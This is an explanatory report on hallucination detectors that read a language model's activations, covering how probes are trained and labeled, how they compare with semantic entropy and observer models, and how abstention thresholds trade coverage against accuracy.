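# How hallucination detectors trained on model activations trade abstention against accuracy

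## What a hallucination detector is and what abstaining means

A hallucination detector is a small classifier that runs alongside a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It takes some of the numbers the model computes while producing an answer and returns a score for how likely that answer is to be wrong. "Hallucination" here means a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found 31 different frameworks for the term, and itself counts every error a model makes as a hallucination. The differences between definitions hardly matter for short factual questions, where the answer is right or wrong.

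The town of Tiztoutine is in Morocco. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give an example of how a model can get this wrong: "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of Niger." A model writes one small piece of text at a time and does not go back. Many African countries have names that begin with "the republic of", so those words are a likely continuation. But Morocco is not a republic, so once the model has written them, it can complete the sentence fluently with "Niger" but not with the correct answer.

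Suppose a detector gives this sentence a score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the operator withholds any answer that scores above 0.5, a cut-off called the threshold. The user then sees "I don't know" instead of "Niger". This is called abstention. It keeps the user from forming a false belief, but the user still doesn't know where Tiztoutine is. The detector may also give 0.9 to a correct answer about another town, and then the user won't see that answer either.

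Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess instead of admitting uncertainty in large part because of how they are trained and graded. If a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", a guess can only help the score, and developers tune their models to do well on such tests.

The wording of an answer is a weak sign of whether it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a system that withheld only hedged answers would miss them. AUROC, the usual measure of how well a signal separates wrong answers from correct ones, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. Hedging had an AUROC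 of 0.56, where random guessing would give 0.5.

Asking the model directly works better, at least on short questions. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had two open models from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, judge their own statements. The AUROCs were between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia, but between 0.58 and 0.68 on sentences from long, detailed texts. The replies can also be inconsistent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named the brown, fibrous kind of coal (lignite) when asked directly, but said it didn't know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question. Results like these are the practical reason for using the model's activations instead.

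### Tokens, layers, activations and probes

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. The year 2002, for example, may be split into two tokens, "20" and "02". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list, using the lists for earlier tokens as well. After the final layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats the process.

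An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. Both models that Azaria and Mitchell used, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A fifteen-token answer therefore produces 480 activations, or nearly two million numbers, and the user sees none of them.

None of these numbers comes with a label, and no one of them need mean "this is wrong". A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, here the correctness of an answer, from an activation. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies every number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

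$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $p$ the score. Training finds values of $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ that give high scores to answers already marked wrong and low scores to answers marked right. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the detector has 4,097 values to learn, compared with roughly seven billion in the model itself. Since the model computes its activations anyway, scoring an answer takes almost no extra computation.

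A detector is a probe whose score estimates the chance of an error. It needs access to the model's activations, which the model's operator has but a customer who receives only text does not. Most published tests therefore use open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect layer by layer.

### Four cases and three outcomes

An answer is either correct or wrong, and the detector either flags it or doesn't, so there are four cases. The counts below are from an invented example in which a model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right.

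| | Detector flags the answer | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is wrong (40)** | Caught error: 30 | Missed error: 10 |
| **Answer is correct (60)** | False alarm: 12 | Correct answer given: 48 |

If the system withholds every flagged answer, the user sees 48 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 42 refusals. The user cannot distinguish caught errors from false alarms, and so cannot tell that 12 of the 42 withheld answers were correct. SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, scores models on the same three outcomes, labeled correct, incorrect and not attempted.

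Three ratios describe the result. Coverage is the share of all questions that receive an answer, which Obeso and colleagues call the attempt rate. Overall accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. Conditional accuracy is the share of given answers that are correct.

| | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100/100 = 100% | 58/100 = 58% |
| Overall accuracy | 60/100 = 60% | 48/100 = 48% |
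| Conditional accuracy | 60/100 = 60% | 48/58 = 83% |

One could therefore truthfully report that the detector raised accuracy from 60% to 83% or that it lowered it to 48%. An accuracy claim in this field is nearly meaningless without its denominator.

Abstention can also come from the model itself, since many models decline some questions unprompted, and certain ways of building a detector make them do so more often. A plain linear probe leaves the model's text unchanged, but Obeso and colleagues also trained detectors with LoRA adapters, small trainable additions inside the model that can change what it writes. In one of their examples, the original model solved the anagram "O UGLY NINE" as "Lynyrd Skynyrd", which uses the wrong letters, while the version with adapters replied that it could not solve it. Obeso and colleagues offer such cases as anecdotes and saw the effect only in some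 configurations. The user gets the same third outcome whether the model declines or a filter withholds its answer, so a count of refusals alone does not show which happened.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

In statistics, a "positive" is whatever the researcher has chosen to label 1. Obeso and colleagues label hallucinations 1, as do Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* and the code of *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for comparing detectors. Under this coding, a false positive is a correct answer that the detector flagged. When Obeso and colleagues report results "at 10% false positive rate", the detector flags one in ten of the correct names, dates and other details.

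Orgad and colleagues use the opposite coding, with 1 for a correct answer, and the classifier of Azaria and Mitchell likewise returns the probability that a statement is true. Read that way, a false positive is a wrong answer that passes as right, which is the very thing a detector exists to stop. Everyday talk about AI errors often uses the term in this sense as well. Two teams could both announce that they had halved their false positives and have done opposite things. (The AUROC, at least, comes out the same under either coding.)

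In this report, a **false alarm** is a correct answer that the detector flags. A **wrong answer given** is a wrong answer that reaches the user, which means the detector missed the error if one was in use.

Whether it is worse to withhold a true statement or to let a false one through depends on the use. Azaria and Mitchell thought it better to delete a true sentence, or mark it as unsure, than to promote a false one. That seems right for drug doses but is less obvious for trivia questions.

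### Where detectors came from

Shortly before the current detectors appeared, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied whether models could predict their own errors. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, they showed models of up to 52 billion parameters their own answers and asked for the probability that each was true. They also trained models, with an extra output attached, to estimate from the question alone whether they would answer correctly, and called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". P(IK) worked well on the kind of question used in training. A model trained on trivia could also predict, to a useful degree, which mathematics and coding problems it would get right, but its probabilities on those problems did not match how often it succeeded.

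Azaria and Mitchell trained a separate classifier on a language model's hidden states, without changing the model, using 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. They tested the classifier on each topic after training it on the other five, so that it could not rely on facts it had learned about the test topic. Half the sentences were true, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7B, using the best of the five layers they tried for each model.

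Most of those sentences came from templates, though, and a working detector has to judge text the model generates. On 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, accuracy at the best layer was only 64%, and it rose to 71% after Azaria and Mitchell used some of the sentences to choose a better threshold. These results were promising but not good enough for a usable tool, although the paper's title suggests that a model knows when it lies.

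Orgad and colleagues then compared probes at different tokens. Earlier work had mostly probed the last token of the answer or of the question, but they found the most informative activation at the token that decides whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the exact answer. The gain was much smaller for Llama-3-8b-instruct on the same dataset, from 0.81 to 0.83. In the Mistral test, a probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already reached 0.76, so a good part of what a detector picks up may concern the question rather than the answer.

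Later work made detectors simpler and faster. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes the move from multilayer classifiers to linear ones, based on evidence that models represent truth along a direction in activation space. By 2025, Obeso and colleagues were scoring each token as the model produced it, so a system could stop mid-answer. *OpenHalDet* still includes a version of Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 multilayer design among the methods it compares.

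The larger change was that researchers became more cautious about claiming that probes work across tasks. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one kind of task rarely outperformed the model's own output probabilities on another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion and rejected the idea of a universal "geometry of truth". Mrykhin and Malykh found the same problem in recent tests on Google's Gemma 3 12B. They trained linear probes on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions) and tested them on the third. The AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.57, barely above chance.

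It is also unclear what the probes detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) links the apparent representation of truth to superficial resemblance. A detector can still be useful on the kind of question it was trained for, but these claims make it risky to assume that a good score on one dataset will hold on others.

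### What a lower error count costs

Obeso and colleagues tried withholding answers on SimpleQA, which is hard for the models they used. Without intervention, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and was right on 27.9% of those. With a detector and a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and was right on 50.4%. Multiplying the figures out gives the counts per 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
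|---|---|---|---|
| Without detector | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| With detector | 10 | 9 | 81 |

Abstaining removed more than four fifths of the wrong answers and more than half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues call this tradeoff impractical for users who expect both accuracy and help.

Those are averages over a whole benchmark, and the trade-off may vary with the difficulty of the question. On questions that a model nearly always gets right, a detector has few errors to catch and many correct answers to lose. The reverse holds on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong, but the few correct answers there may be the hardest for a user to find elsewhere. Kadavath and colleagues raised a related concern in 2022, that a classifier trained to predict whether a model knows an answer might only be learning how hard the question is in general. Such a detector would withhold correct answers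 to hard questions along with the errors. The question is therefore what happens to the number of correct answers when a detector lowers the number of wrong ones, and whether the effect differs between easy and hard questions.

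## Training a detector on a model's activations

A detector learns from examples of a model's right and wrong answers. To collect them, the developer asks the model a set of questions, saves its answers and activations, and labels each answer right or wrong. The developer then chooses a layer and a token position to read, trains the detector on most of the answers, and tests it on the rest.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trains a probe at every layer on the hidden state of each answer's last token, using only 400 examples for each pairing of model and dataset. It uses 70% of the examples for training, 10% for validation (choices made along the way) and 20% for the final test. The test set has only 80 answers, so each one changes the measured accuracy by 1.25 percentage points.

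### From answers to a fitted probe

The training answers should be ones the model wrote itself, because those contain the kinds of mistake the detector will have to catch. Trivia questions are the easiest to label, since they come with reference answers. Mrykhin and Malykh checked whether the reference appeared somewhere in the model's short answer. This is easy to do, but it fails when the model words a correct answer differently, or mentions the correct answer while reasoning and then gives a different one. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave the question, the reference and the model's answer to GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and asked whether the answer was correct.

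With labels in hand, the developer can fit the linear probe from the previous section. For the token at position $i$, read at layer $\ell$, the score is

$$p_i = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} + b\big)$$

As before, $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to make a penalty called binary cross-entropy as small as possible:

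$$\mathrm{BCE}(y, p) = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The label $y$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. A detector score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the answer was wrong and 2.30 if it was correct, so the detector's confident mistakes dominate the total loss.

A probe with thousands of weights can memorize its training answers. One probe in *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), trained on 15,090 responses, reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on those responses but only 0.80 on new ones. Compressing each activation to 512 numbers before fitting raised the AUROC on new responses to 0.89. A stronger penalty on large weights worked slightly better, so the improvement came from constraining the probe rather than from compression in particular.

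More complex probes may not detect hallucinations any better than a linear one. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that most of the signal in three models of about 7 billion parameters was the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Logistic regression, the linear probe above, reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more complex designs. However, they used controlled pairs of examples and limit their claims to that setting.

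Studies differ on which layer is best to read. Bhatnagar and colleagues got their best results around layer 20 of 28 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, but around layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the best layers were typically 7 to 11 layers from the end. Rathmayr and colleagues found that the middle worked best, and that reading the final layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08. The last layers may work less well because they discard information that the model doesn't need for choosing the next token, an explanation Bhatnagar and colleagues favor.

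A practical way to choose a layer is to compare several on validation data and use the test data only after choosing. Picking the layer that does best on the test data makes the detector look better than it is. The main results in *DRIFT* use the best-performing layer for each combination of model and dataset, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

### Labeling long answers entity by entity

Obeso and colleagues labeled individual entities (names, dates, places, quantities and citations) rather than whole answers, because in a page of text most statements may be true and a few invented. Each entity occupies a specific run of tokens, called a span, so a probe can score it as soon as the model writes it.

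They started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts that ask for factual detail, and wrote a set ten times larger called LongFact++. Most of the new prompts were questions about 1,000 narrow topics, such as viral DNA replication in herpesviruses, with 20 questions per topic. The rest asked for biographies, research summaries with references, and the facts of landmark American court cases. Each prompt also asked for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, which gives a model many chances to make a factual error.

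Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then read each response, picked out the entities and searched the web for evidence. It labeled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and Obeso and colleagues counted the last two labels as hallucinations. An entity also had to be correct in context, so a real person given someone else's birth date would fail. Claude occasionally returned an entity that was not in the response, and the pipeline discarded any span it could not match word for word.

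These labels are coarser than the errors. If a model writes "born in 2002" about someone born in 2001, the whole phrase gets the label 1 although only the last token, "02", is wrong. Training every token in the phrase toward a high score would teach the probe to suspect the word "born". The loss that Obeso and colleagues used deals with this by combining two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in T} a_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega\sum_{s \in S}\mathrm{BCE}\Big(y_s,\ \max_{i \in s} p_i\Big)$$

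The first sum runs over all tokens $T$ in the response. The factor $a_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a labeled span and 1 elsewhere, so that the many tokens outside the spans don't dominate the sum. The second sum runs over the labeled spans $S$ and uses only the highest score in each.

Suppose the four tokens of the hallucinated span "born in 2002" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The token-level penalties add up to 6.3 before the factor of 10, and nearly all of that comes from the three harmless tokens. The span-maximum penalty is only 0.11. For a true entity, the span-maximum penalty is small only if every token scores low. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first gets feedback on every token and then concentrates on the most informative one in each span.

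The probe reads activations from the layer 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The training set had about 25,000 responses, of which 22,000 were long ones from five open models and 3,000 were short trivia answers from the two Llama models.

### Semantic entropy and the results on long answers

The main rival to a trained detector is semantic entropy, which needs no labels. The idea is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree in meaning. Obeso and colleagues sampled ten answers and had GPT-4.1 group them, putting two together if each implied the other. If $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, semantic entropy is

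$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c)$$

Suppose a model is asked ten times which country Tiztoutine is in, and it answers Morocco, which is correct, six times, Niger three times and Algeria once. The semantic entropy of these answers is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers were Morocco, but also if all ten were Niger. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning, so it can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time.

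For long texts, Obeso and colleagues cut the response off just before each entity and sampled ten continuations, so a response with 50 entities would need 500 continuations. The table compares this method with their two detectors on Llama-3.3-70B. It gives the AUROC first, then recall at a 10% false-alarm rate, which is the share of false entities a method catches when it also flags one true entity in ten.

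| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.72 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 / 0.26 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.91 / 0.71 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 / 0.40 | 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.65 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.87 can still make many mistakes in use. In a hypothetical text with 100 entities, 20 of them false, the linear probe at a 10% false-alarm rate would flag about 13 of the false entities and 8 of the true ones. It would miss the other 7 false entities, and more than a third of its warnings would be wrong. At the same false-alarm rate, semantic entropy would catch about 8 of the false entities.

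The trained detectors did not always score highest. On TriviaQA with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities scored 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe. On MATH, semantic entropy and the linear probe scored about the same (0.85 and 0.84). All the TriviaQA scores are also inflated because the test left out questions that the model got right only some of the time.

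The MATH result is more surprising, since the training data contained no mathematics and a worked solution has no entities to check. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by the highest probe score on any of its tokens, and they take the result as a sign that the probes detect correctness more broadly. They may be right, but if models write longer solutions to harder problems, length alone could produce part of the effect, because a longer solution has more tokens that could score high. The result also fits poorly with the near-chance transfer that Mrykhin and Malykh found between trivia, medicine and school mathematics.

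Probes trained on long answers transferred to short answers better than the reverse. For Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes on trivia. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below long-answer probes on long answers, regardless of how many trivia examples they were trained on. This makes detectors for long answers more expensive to train, because trivia labels are nearly free and long-form labels are not.

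Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes in 2024. Such a probe predicts a question's semantic entropy from the model's activations, which takes less compute than measuring it directly because no sampling is needed at the time of use. Training the probe requires many sampled answers but no answer key. The probe probably shares semantic entropy's weakness at detecting consistent errors, since it is trained to predict semantic entropy. According to Obeso and colleagues, these probes are competitive with full semantic entropy but somewhat less accurate.

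### Errors in the labels

The labels for long answers come from a language model, which can be wrong. To measure how often, Obeso and colleagues had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 known errors across 100 texts. The labeling model found 729 of the errors (80.6%), but it also marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as unsupported. In a separate check of 50 entities from real responses, a human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels.

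The second error rate does more damage because true entities usually outnumber false ones. If the same rates held for a text with 80 true entities and 20 false, the annotator would correctly mark about 16 as hallucinated and wrongly mark about 13. Nearly half of the "hallucinated" labels would be wrong, and a probe trained on them would learn to flag true entities that are hard to confirm through a web search.

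The missed errors do less harm during training. The annotator correctly labeled every inserted error it picked out, so it missed errors only by passing over the phrase altogether. The tokens in those phrases count as ordinary text, with a weight of 1 instead of 10, so scoring them high adds little to the probe's loss.

The same annotator also labeled the test data, so its errors would keep a perfect detector's AUROC below 1, and a detector that had learned the annotator's habits would score higher for reproducing them. As a partial check, Obeso and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 of the test responses. With the new labels, the Llama-3.1-8B detector's AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923, which suggests that a few of its apparent mistakes were the first annotator's. However, two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, and there were only 50 human checks.

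Labeling entities leaves out some errors by design. For example, a sentence can link a real senator to a real treaty he had nothing to do with, without containing a false name. The annotator sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, so the detectors were trained on some of these errors, but not systematically.

### Adapters and the KL penalty

Adapters improve detection because they let training reshape the activations that the probe reads. The same activations also produce the model's next words, so the text changes too. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

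$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second term counts. The second term had two versions. One was ordinary language-model training, which rewards the adapted model for predicting the next token in the text. The other was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's and is zero when the two are identical.

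The comparison below is for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's responses to the original's, so 50% means no change in quality. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Detector | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no second term | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
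| Adapters, language-model term, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, KL term, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

With the KL penalty at 0.5, the detector kept nearly all of its advantage over the linear probe, and the model's writing and knowledge showed no loss. This looks like the setting to use. Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL penalty and used it when they tested withholding answers.

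Their headline detection scores, however, come mostly from the third row's setting, which made the smaller model's responses clearly worse. The 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B on long answers is therefore the score of a detector that changes the model. Judging by the smaller model, the KL version would probably score nearly as high, but the published comparison doesn't include the 70B model.

### Reading before, during or after the answer

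A probe can read the activations at the question's last token, before the model has written anything. If the hallucination score is high, the system can send the question to a stronger model or look up information instead of generating a bad answer first. Bhatnagar and colleagues built their detector for this use. It is a small neural network of 3 to 37 million parameters that reads one intermediate layer, and running it takes less than 0.1% of the computation the model needs for a single token.

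On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.87 from the question alone and 0.94 when it also had the answer. Semantic entropy, which needs several complete answers, reached 0.78. Across three models and four datasets, the question-only version beat semantic entropy in 11 of 12 cases, and including the answer added 1 to 7 points in every case. The detector can miss a falsehood that the model learned from its training data, because the model may show no uncertainty about it.

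Mrykhin and Malykh tried to improve detection at either position by changing the model's input. Their prompt embedding probes add a few extra vectors to the input, usually at the beginning. These vectors don't correspond to words, and training adjusts them along with the probe's weights while the model itself stays fixed. Five vectors of 4,096 numbers plus a linear probe have 24,577 trainable values. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, a newer Alibaba model, the AUROC for probes applied after the answer rose from 0.76 to 0.86.

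When applied before the model answered, the same method still beat an ordinary linear probe in 8 of 9 combinations of model and dataset, even though the probe read the finished answer. An early reading can therefore be good enough to act on. The gains were much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question. When Mrykhin and Malykh held out school mathematics from training, adding the vectors lowered the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.52.

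Reading the activations while the model answers lets the system stop as soon as something looks wrong. Hallucinations get easier to detect as the answer goes on. In *DRIFT*, the detector's AUROC on multi-step multiple-choice reasoning questions rose steadily by 4.9 points between the first 5% of the answer and the end.

Scoring individual tokens has not always worked. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), linear probes on hidden states reached only 0.54 to 0.57, while a method that needs no hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.83. Testing each of Llama-2-7B-chat's 32 layers separately did not help. Obeso and colleagues used labels checked against the web and scored each entity by its highest-scoring token, which may explain some of the gap between their result and this one, but the two are hard to reconcile fully.

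The developer then has to decide which tokens' activations to use. As the previous section described, Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the tokens of the exact answer, but a person or program first has to find those tokens in the text. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole response, which beat the best single position they tried by at least 0.10 AUROC. Their responses were summaries and other longer texts, where an unsupported statement could be anywhere, so averaging makes more sense there than for a one-word answer.

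Another approach trains more than one probe for the same position. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, first fitted an ordinary probe at the exact answer tokens. They then blocked the model from carrying information from the key words of the question into the answer, and checked whether the probe's verdict changed. For some answers it did and for others it didn't, so they trained a separate probe for each group. A third probe estimates which group a new answer belongs to and weights the other two accordingly:

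$$p = \pi\,p_Q + (1-\pi)\,p_A$$

$p_Q$ is the score from the probe for answers that depend on the question, $p_A$ is the score from the other probe, and $\pi$ is the estimated probability that the answer belongs to the first group. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, this mixture reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.78 for a single probe. Combining two ordinary probes instead of the specialized ones gave 0.79, so most of the gain came from the specialization. Luo and colleagues reached 0.83 by adjusting how strongly the answer draws on the question before taking the reading.

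### Reading a second model

All of these detectors need the activations of the model that wrote the answer. Another approach applies the probe to the activations of a second model, called an observer, which reads the finished text without generating any.

In 2025, Obeso and colleagues ran each of their five detectors on the other models' responses. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of what the detector reached on its own model's text. Detectors on larger models did better, perhaps because a detector can hardly confirm a fact that its model hasn't learned. Text from larger models was harder to judge. Mrykhin and Malykh found much the same on trivia, where the largest of their models, Qwen3-32B, was typically the best detector even for answers it had not written.

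Rathmayr and colleagues present the observer as a new idea. It had been tested before, but their study of it is the most thorough. Their task also differed from those in the earlier tests. A model receives some documents and a question, and the detector must judge whether the documents support the model's response. The observer receives the documents too, so it can compare the response with them and doesn't need prior knowledge of the facts.

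Probes were trained on RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people had marked the unsupported passages. Using activations from four observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probes reached an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.89 on 2,700 test responses. Prompting the same models to judge whether the response was supported gave only 0.42 to 0.73, though with a single untuned prompt. Averaging the best probe's score with that of a separate text classifier raised the AUROC to 0.92.

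Those figures pool responses from six models whose error rates ran from 9% to 56%, so a detector can gain some accuracy just by distinguishing models with low error rates from those with high ones. When tested on one model's responses at a time, the best probe averaged 0.86 AUROC. It scored 0.81 on GPT-4's responses, but that estimate is imprecise because only 42 of the 450 responses contained an error. Removing one model's responses from the training set lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, and unsupported statements by current models may be harder to detect.

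Whether a document supports a claim is also a different question from whether the claim is true. When Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on question-answering data with no documents and tested them on RAGTruth, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.72. Those probes differed in other ways too, but a gap of at least 0.08 remained after correcting for the largest difference. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) applies observers at the level of spans, with labels that mark where each hallucinated span begins and continues.

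### Compute, access and retraining

The methods differ more in what they require than in how well they work. The table lists each method's running cost, the access an operator needs, and what the operator must do when replacing the answering model.

| Method | Extra work for each answer | Access to the answering model | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A weighted sum per reading | Activations | Refit the probe |
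| Probe with adapters | Small additions inside the model | Weights and activations | Retrain adapters and probe |
| Prompt embedding probe | A reading with the added vectors in the input | Input vectors and activations | Retrain vectors and probe |
| Observer probe | One pass through a second model | Text only | Often nothing, but test again |
| Semantic entropy | About ten more answers, plus grouping them | Repeated sampling | Nothing |
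| Semantic entropy probe | A weighted sum per reading | Activations | Sample again and refit |

An observer's extra pass took 60 to 198 milliseconds on an A100 data-center graphics processor, depending on the observer's size. That is too slow to check every token as it appears but fast enough to check a finished response before the user sees it. An observer is also the only one of these trained detectors that a customer can use on a model available only through a commercial interface.

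Fitting the probe is rarely the most time-consuming part of training a detector. Obeso and colleagues trained the adapters for Llama-3.1-8B in under two hours on one H100 GPU. Prompt embeddings can take longer because training them runs the whole model repeatedly. Mrykhin and Malykh needed about 85 minutes for Qwen3-8B on trivia and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on school mathematics.

Labels for long answers cost more. Labeling the 22,000 long responses in the training set of Obeso and colleagues costs roughly $15,000, at about $0.70 each. An operator who changes models may not have to pay that again. A detector for Mistral-Small-24B trained on labeled text from Llama-3.1-8B scored within 0.02 AUROC of one trained on Mistral's own text. The operator can run the old labeled responses through the new model and fit a new probe to the resulting activations.

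A detector may need to be refitted even when the model is nominally the same. Operators often store a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, which shifts its activations slightly. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used different precisions in training and testing, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

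## Setting the threshold and measuring the trade-off

The operator of a trained detector still has to choose its threshold. A lower threshold withholds more wrong answers, but also more correct ones. This problem arose long before language models. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings when designing a system to recognize printed characters. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described an optimum rule for rejecting inputs and related the error rate to the rejection rate. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), El-Yaniv and Wiener called the subject selective classification and framed it as a trade-off between risk and coverage. The broader term is selective prediction.

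Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to deep neural networks. Their system has two parts, a predictor $f$ and a selector $g$. For a language model, $f(x)$ is the model's answer to the question $x$, and $g$ is the detector together with its threshold. The system gives the answer when $g(x)$ is 1 and abstains when it is 0. Selective risk $R$ is the share of the given answers that are wrong. With coverage written as $\phi$, the two measures are

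$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}$$

The loss $\ell$ is 1 if the answer is wrong, judged against the true answer $y$, and 0 if it is right. In the earlier example of 100 questions, 10 of the 58 answers given were wrong, so selective risk was 17%.

An operator can assign a penalty to errors and look for the best total score. Another option is to cap the selective risk and answer as many questions as the cap allows, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the bounded-improvement model. A third is to fix a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible, which the same paper calls the bounded-abstention model. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose the cap because penalties are often hard to set, for example when a self-driving car has to decide whether to hand over to its driver. The version with penalties is easier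 to solve, though. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), earlier work had found the best strategy under a cap only in special cases.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, giving it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is better than abstaining when it is above zero, which happens when

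$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the system should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the system should always answer, and Kalai and colleagues see this incentive to guess in common benchmarks.

A detector estimates the probability that an answer is wrong, so the rule is to withhold any answer that scores $1/(1+L)$ or more. Obeso and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 on SimpleQA, which is right if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a correct one ($L = 1$). If the penalty is three times the credit ($L = 3$), the threshold should be 0.25.

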